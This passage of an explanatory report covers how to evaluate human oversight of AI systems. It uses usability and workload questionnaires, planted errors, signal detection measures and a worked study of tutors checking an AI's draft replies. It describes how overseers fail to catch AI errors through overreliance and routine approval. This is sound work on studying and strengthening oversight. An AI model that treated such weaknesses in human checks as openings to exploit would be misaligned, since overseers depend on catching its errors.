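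| Reject or override its output | Nothing | Whether they reject wrong outputs and keep correct ones |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Only general ease of use | Whether they stop it in time during a drill |

A system with no stop button could still get an excellent SUS score from people who never needed to stop it. A poor score is more informative, because an overseer who can't work the controls is unlikely to intervene in time. But the score might also be low because some SUS statements count training and caution against the system.

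*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses two main ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that there is a stop button and that overseers have had training. This is cheap, but an organisation could meet every item and still have overseers who miss serious errors. The auditor could instead observe people overseeing the system and measure whether they detect errors, intervene when necessary and override bad decisions. Such studies are expensive, and their results may not carry over to another workplace or an updated system.

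The requirement about overreliance is particularly hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that the law focuses on providers' duties, although overreliance also depends on the context in which people use a system. An overseer who knows about the risk might still approve wrong answers at the end of a long shift.

Researchers observing overseers also need a standard for what counts as an error. They could plant a wrong formula in one of ALA's answers and count how many tutors noticed it. A hint that gives away too much of the solution would be harder to use as a test, because the tutors disagreed about how ALA should behave. The teaching team would have to decide how much help ALA should give before anyone could measure how well the tutors enforced that decision.

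## What the studies have in common and how to compare interfaces across skill levels

None of the main studies so far had large groups of both novices and experts rate the same two interfaces. This table compares eight of them.

| Study | Raters, and how the researchers defined skill | Did the same people rate both? | SUS or NASA-TLX | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-CAD and SolidWorks | 20 students and staff, by self-rated CAD skill | Yes | No significant difference | 19 finished in AR-CAD, 15 in SolidWorks (not significant) |
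| Geoscience software | 262 professionals, by experience with the product | No, each rated one product | SUS about 10 points higher among the most experienced | None published |
| One-key typing | 98 people new to the keyboard, no skill groups | No | Workload no higher at the faster speed | Twice as many steps, similar typing speed |
| Atelier photo editor | 12 editors, by self-rated skill | Yes | No significant difference | 11 preferred the AI version |
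| METR's first trial | 16 developers, all experts on their projects | They worked with and without AI | Not used | AI added 19% to task time, but they believed it saved 20% |
| Robot sheepdog | 24 people, no comparison by skill | Yes | Workload 11 points lower with commands | Twice as many animals penned |
| Advice about meals | 199 online workers, by enjoyment of thinking | Each rated two of six designs | Not used; similar questions slightly favoured the simple designs | Simple designs led to more wrong choices (64% against 48%) |
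| AI assistant ALA | 8 tutors, all competent in statistics | Yes, before and after the changes | SUS tended to improve | Tutors still didn't know whether their comments helped |

### Where the scores matched performance

The ratings agreed best with performance in the sheepdog game, where people could watch the flock and a live score. Agreement was poorest when people couldn't see their mistakes. Those who followed wrong advice about meals didn't know it was wrong, and the developers in METR's trial never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Visible results may make ratings more trustworthy, but the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and questions, and none varied only whether people could see their mistakes.

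Atelier's two versions got similar scores and took people about the same time, but the scores missed a strong preference.

Ratings also seem to show differences between versions better when the same people rate every version. Kuo and colleagues had 162 people write emails, shop on a mock website, or question a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did an ordinary version of one task and two harder versions, one more complex and one more awkwardly presented. Average raw TLX was significantly higher for both harder versions of all three tasks, even when the gap was only 3.4 points. In the typing test by Babaei and colleagues, each person rated only one speed, and those who typed at the faster speed gave no higher ratings. The two studies' tasks were too different for this contrast to prove much, but it fits the argument that people need something to compare a task with.

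### A study of two oversight interfaces

Suppose a university wants to compare two interfaces that tutors would use to check an AI's draft replies to statistics students. Interface A makes tutors check each step of a reply. Interface B shows the whole reply, with buttons to approve or reject it.

With both interfaces, tutors check each reply before a student receives it. People can also oversee an AI by setting limits in advance or reviewing its records later, but the timing should be the same for both interfaces because it could affect workload. Faas and colleagues warn that a person who has to approve every output provides no oversight if approval becomes routine. The study therefore has to measure whether tutors catch errors, as well as how they rate the interfaces.

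The researchers would start by measuring three kinds of experience separately.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Domain skill | Have tutors mark a set of statistics answers without AI |
| Tool familiarity | Count their previous sessions with A, B or similar software |
| AI experience | Ask how often they use AI, and test whether they recognise its typical errors |

The AI question needs separate parts for experience using AI and understanding of it, because the two can differ. The tutors who oversaw ALA rated their experience with AI tools at 4 out of 5 on average, but their understanding of language models at 3.25.

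Everyone should practise until they reach a set standard. For example, the standard could be using every control without help and catching eight of ten obvious errors, such as a reply to the wrong question, in two consecutive practice rounds. Catching these errors shouldn't require much knowledge of statistics, because the aim is to make people equally good with the interface, not equally good at the subject. In the sheepdog game, Yadav and colleagues gave everyone one 90-second practice round with each interface, which equalises practice time but not skill. Studies should also report how long each person takes to reach the standard. If novices need three hours to learn interface A, their ratings after training won't include that time.

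Each tutor checks 100 replies with A and a different 100 with B. Half of each skill group starts with A, and the researchers swap the two sets of replies for half of the people in each order. This makes four arrangements, and the novices and the experts are each split evenly among them. Neutral names also help. Amin and colleagues called the two versions of Atelier "A" and "B" in their final questionnaire, so participants couldn't tell from the names which one should win.

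The researchers plant 20 errors in each set of 100 replies and have several statisticians confirm that the other 80 replies are correct. The errors should range from a wrong formula to a right answer with faulty reasoning. Tutors know that some replies contain errors, but not how many.

Planted errors can reveal failures that overseers don't notice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, then on 60%, 50% and finally none. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

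Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Their first judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, but their final answers got worse, so they must sometimes have given up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Deciding first had reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but it didn't help here. On the last ten sounds, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% of those who saw the AI's answer first. (Those ten sounds also came with mismatched pictures, so the final drop may not be due to the AI's advice alone.)

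Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did no better than the AI when it was 90% accurate. When it was less reliable, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. To apply both standards, the tutor study needs to measure the AI's accuracy alone and have tutors check a set of replies without any AI verdict or highlighting.

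After each set, tutors fill in SUS and the standard raw TLX form, then rate the effort of using the controls separately from the effort of judging the replies. The published results should include all six TLX subscales for each skill group, with the average change and its standard deviation.

Ratings from a first session can't show how the interfaces will feel after a month, or whether tutors will still read carefully. Tutors could go on to use each interface for six weeks of ordinary work, half of them starting with A, and repeat the questionnaires in weeks 1, 3 and 6. In this phase the researchers would plant only one or two errors per hundred replies, because an error in every fifth reply would probably make tutors more suspicious than they would be at work. At 200 replies a week, each tutor would still see 12 to 24 planted errors per interface. The software would have to stop these replies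 from reaching students, whatever the tutor decided. The researchers should also keep the ratings of tutors who drop out, to guard against survivorship bias.

### Calculating the interaction

The skill-by-interface interaction is the experts' mean change minus the novices' mean change. Here are some invented SUS scores.

| Group | Interface A | Interface B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
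| Novices | 55 | 75 | +20 |
| Experts | 65 | 75 | +10 |

Interaction = 10 − 20 = −10

Both groups prefer B, but its advantage is 10 points smaller among experts. With NASA-TLX the signs mean the opposite, because a fall in workload is an improvement. In the Atelier study, average workload on a scale from 1 to 7 went from 2.47 to 2.44 among professionals and from 3.17 to 2.36 among intermediates when they had the AI's proposals:

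Interaction = −0.03 − (−0.81) = +0.78

That equals 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with the larger reduction among intermediates. It would be an important difference if it were real, but with six people in each group it wasn't significant (p = 0.106). The AR-CAD study had a similar problem. Talha and colleagues report that workload was slightly higher in AR-CAD among experienced designers and higher in SolidWorks among novices, but that workload wasn't significantly related to expertise.

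The number of people needed depends on how much individual changes vary. In the AR-CAD study, the differences between each person's two SUS scores had a standard deviation of about 31. With that figure, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point interaction requires:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (31 ÷ 10)² ≈ 151 people per group

Because the standard deviation has to be estimated, a small correction raises this to about 152 per group, or 304 people in total. The formula starts with a 2 because each group's average change has its own sampling error. Detecting an average change of 10 points across everyone, without comparing the groups, would take fewer than 80 people. A study big enough to show which interface people prefer can therefore be much too small to show whether novices and experts differ.

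The standard deviation of 31 is uncertain because it comes from only 20 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 to 45, so the study could need anywhere from under 90 to over 320 people per group. A pilot study with the actual interfaces would give a better estimate.

Experts will usually be harder to recruit than novices, and extra novices can't fully replace them. With fewer than 76 experts, no number of novices would give the same precision as two groups of 152. Repeated ratings can help more. If half of the variance in people's changes comes from passing influences such as a bad day, averaging four ratings of each interface reduces the number needed to about 94 people per group.

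A smaller study can still be worth doing if the researchers publish the interval around the estimated interaction. With 30 people per group, that interval would extend about 16 points on either side of the estimate, so an estimate of −10 would be compatible with anything from −26 to +6.

### Testing whether the groups' scores are comparable

The calculation above assumes measurement invariance, meaning that SUS measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Researchers can test this with a multi-group factor analysis. They start with a model in which the statements cluster the same way for novices and experts, but loadings and intercepts can differ between the groups. They then require equal loadings, and finally equal intercepts too. If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, the groups differ in that respect. A common rule of thumb is to reject the step if the comparative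 fit index, which is at most 1, falls by more than 0.01.

| What differs between the groups | Comparison to avoid | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How the statements cluster | Any comparison of total SUS scores | Answers to each statement |
| Loadings | The size of the groups' changes | Whether each group's score rose or fell, and the size of the change within that group |
| Intercepts only | The groups' scores for one interface | The interaction, if the intercepts are the same for both interfaces |

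The condition in the last row needs its own test, because people may answer a statement differently for A and B even if they find them equally usable. Repeated ratings need a similar test across the weeks. Even 152 people per group is a fairly small sample for these tests, so finding no difference doesn't prove invariance.

Often only one or two statements cause the problem. Researchers can then let those statements differ in the model and publish the interaction with and without them. A 10-point interaction equals four steps on the answer scales, summed over the ten statements. If one of those steps comes from statement 10, about having had to learn a lot, the other nine statements differ by three steps out of a possible 36. Dropping statement 10 would then shrink the interaction from −10 to −8.3, and the conclusion would still hold. If most of the difference came from statement 10, the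 researchers should write that the groups disagreed about learning, not about usability in general.

It's less clear that factor analysis suits NASA-TLX. Its subscales often correlate, which Hart takes as a sign that they all reflect "the same underlying entity". But a tutor's physical demand can stay near zero while her mental demand doubles, without any fault in the questionnaire. Publishing every subscale for both groups is safer than relying on one test of the total.

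### Separating detection from caution

A count of caught errors doesn't show whether people can tell good replies from bad ones, because a tutor who rejects every reply will catch every error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes signal detection theory to address this. The theory separates sensitivity (how well people can distinguish errors from correct outputs) from response bias (how readily they report an error when they see some evidence of one). It can also cover unfair outputs, though someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

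*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task and notes that poor attention, motivation or training can make people miss the relevant cues.

The calculation uses two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of errors that a tutor flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct replies that she wrongly flags. The function Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 20% becomes −0.84. Sensitivity (d′) and the threshold for flagging a reply (c) are then:

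d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means the person flags replies on fairly weak evidence, and a positive c means she needs strong evidence.

Suppose a typical tutor gets these results.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Correct replies wrongly flagged, out of 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 82 | 86 |
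| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 | 0 + 1.64 = 1.64 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.22 | 0.82 |
| Raw TLX | 55 | 40 |
| SUS | 60 | 75 |

One tutor's results would be too uncertain to compare the interfaces, because with 20 errors per interface, the difference of 0.48 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.55. The researchers would calculate d′ for each tutor and average over the whole sample. If a tutor catches all 20 errors, Z(H) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total number of errors, which gives a hit rate of 20.5 out of 21.

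An interface can change people's thresholds without changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people decide whether sets of 16 words contained a group of words on a particular theme. Some had no AI, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the designs. But people who got recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those without AI, while those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same threshold. Exploring took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. (A "hit" in this study was finding a theme that was there, not catching the AI in a mistake.)

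Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different threshold. However, knowledgeable people could have the same average threshold as others and still change it less when they get a recommendation. The relevant test is again a skill-by-interface interaction, this time in c. The participants were also lay people, so the study can't show how professionals would respond.

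### Choosing between A and B

If the university looked only at the questionnaires, it would choose B. It would also choose B based on overall accuracy, because most replies are correct and tutors using B rarely flag correct ones. But with B, half of the errors would reach students, compared with a tenth with A.

Part of B's weakness is that tutors flag too little, which clearer instructions might change. Suppose they became as ready to raise false alarms as tutors with A, wrongly flagging 16 of the 80 correct replies. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their hit rate would be:

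Z(H) = 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80, so H ≈ 79%

They would catch about 16 of the 20 errors, which is much better than 10 but still two fewer than with A. (This assumes that the evidence is equally variable for errors and correct replies, which real data might contradict.)

The choice also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A catches eight more errors than B but produces 12 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed error does more than 1.5 times (12 ÷ 8) as much harm as a false alarm.

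That calculation changes when errors are rare. If only 1% of replies contain an error and the two rates stay the same, tutors who check 1,000 replies will catch nine of the ten errors with A and five with B. But they will wrongly flag 198 correct replies with A and about 50 with B. To justify A, a missed error would have to do about 37 times as much harm as a wrongly flagged reply. If the errors are slips in practice exercises, the university might reasonably choose B. A hospital that used similar interfaces to check drug doses would probably still choose A, since a wrong dose can do far more than 37 times the harm of an unnecessary check.

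Skill could change the decision too. Suppose novices catch 6 of the 20 errors with B and 17 with A, while experts catch 14 with B and 19 with A. The averages are the same as in the table, but A helps novices much more than experts. The university could require A for new tutors and consider B for experienced ones, if it can accept them missing six of 20 errors. SUS wouldn't lead to this policy, because novices liked B most in the invented scores above.

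A's higher workload still matters, because tired tutors may stop checking properly. If A's advantage in caught errors disappears by week 6, the first session was a poor guide to later performance. The subscales and the separate effort ratings could help the designers simplify A's controls without weakening the step-by-step check.

The university should set its minimum standard before anyone sees the results. The standard might require tutors to catch at least 80% of planted errors and wrongly flag no more than 25% of correct replies. Only A would meet it, so B's better TLX and SUS scores wouldn't affect the choice. Without a standard set in advance, a team that already likes B could easily find a reason to discount the missed errors.

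### Confidence, second tasks and physical signals

Asking tutors how sure they are of each verdict shows whether they know when they might be wrong. If a tutor claims 90% confidence in 50 verdicts and gets 35 of them (70%) right, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Tutors also need to be accurate, because one who is right half the time and always claims 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but no use as an overseer.

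In the heart-sound study, participants who decided first rated their confidence in their initial judgements lower as the AI got worse, although those judgements stayed about as accurate. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. A single TLX performance rating at the end of the session couldn't have shown this drop in confidence, because it would have combined the first judgements with the final answers. Of the possible additions to the tutor study, confidence ratings seem the most useful for the effort they require.

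A second task can measure how much attention a person has to spare. While checking replies, a tutor might press a key whenever she hears a tone, and slower responses would suggest that the checking takes more of her attention. But Kuo and colleagues note that the second task can itself add to the workload. It might also make tutors miss errors, so the researchers should measure error detection in sessions without the tone. They would also need each person's response time when she is doing nothing else, because some people are slower than others.

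Heart activity, pupil size and brain signals don't depend on what people remember or are willing to report, but researchers disagree about which of them measure workload most reliably, and many require special equipment. They can also respond to things other than workload. Pupils widen with mental effort but narrow in bright light, so a brighter screen could make an interface appear less demanding. These signals may be worth measuring in a long monitoring task, where stopping people to fill in a form would disturb the vigilance being studied. For tutors at a desk, they would probably add little to ratings and planted errors.

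### Workload forecasts from simulated users

Kuo and colleagues tested Synthetic TLX, a possible substitute for human ratings in which an AI agent forecasts a task's workload before any person tries it. The agent was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the tasks were the emails, website and chatbot described above. The researchers varied whether the agent rated the task as an AI or as an imagined person, and whether it only read the materials or also did the task. Forecasts were closest to human ratings when the agent did the task and rated it as an imagined person.

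This table shows total scores for two of the tasks, converted to averages on a scale from 0 to 100. The agent's figures come from the best method.

| Task and version | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary | 48.0 | 9.5 |
| Email, more complex | 52.9 | 15.4 |
| Email, awkwardly presented | 51.4 | 18.6 |
| Website, ordinary | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Website, more complex | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| Website, awkwardly presented | 33.5 | 25.1 |

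The agent correctly predicted that both harder versions would be more work than the ordinary one, but it ranked the two harder websites in the wrong order. People had the most trouble with the awkward website, which showed an item's name only when they moved the pointer over it. The agent overlooked this problem in its explanations. It also reversed the order of the two harder email tasks, although people's ratings of those didn't differ significantly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 reversed the email tasks too.

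Kuo and colleagues therefore advise caution about using an agent to compare two variations of a design. They think it may be able to compare a website before and after a change, but not two versions of the same website that each add a different feature. The tutor study compares two different designs for the same job, A and B, and the forecasts are least reliable for this kind of comparison.

The strongest result, a correlation of 0.83 between the agent's and people's ratings for the chatbot task, is less impressive than it sounds because it covers all six subscales together. Work at a computer requires much more thought than physical effort, so a forecast could achieve a fairly high correlation just by reflecting that difference. A simple statistical correction brought the agent's scores closer to the human scale, but the researchers calculated and tested it on the same human ratings, so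 it may work less well on a new task.

The method could still save time early in a project. Kuo and colleagues built a tool in which an agent tries each new version of a website, thinks aloud and predicts its TLX scores. The university's designers could use something similar to find confusing controls before they ask busy tutors to take part. They couldn't use the predicted scores to judge whether tutors would catch the AI's errors. There is also no evidence yet that the agent can predict how novices and experts will differ, because the researchers told it to imagine being a person but didn't vary that person's expertise.
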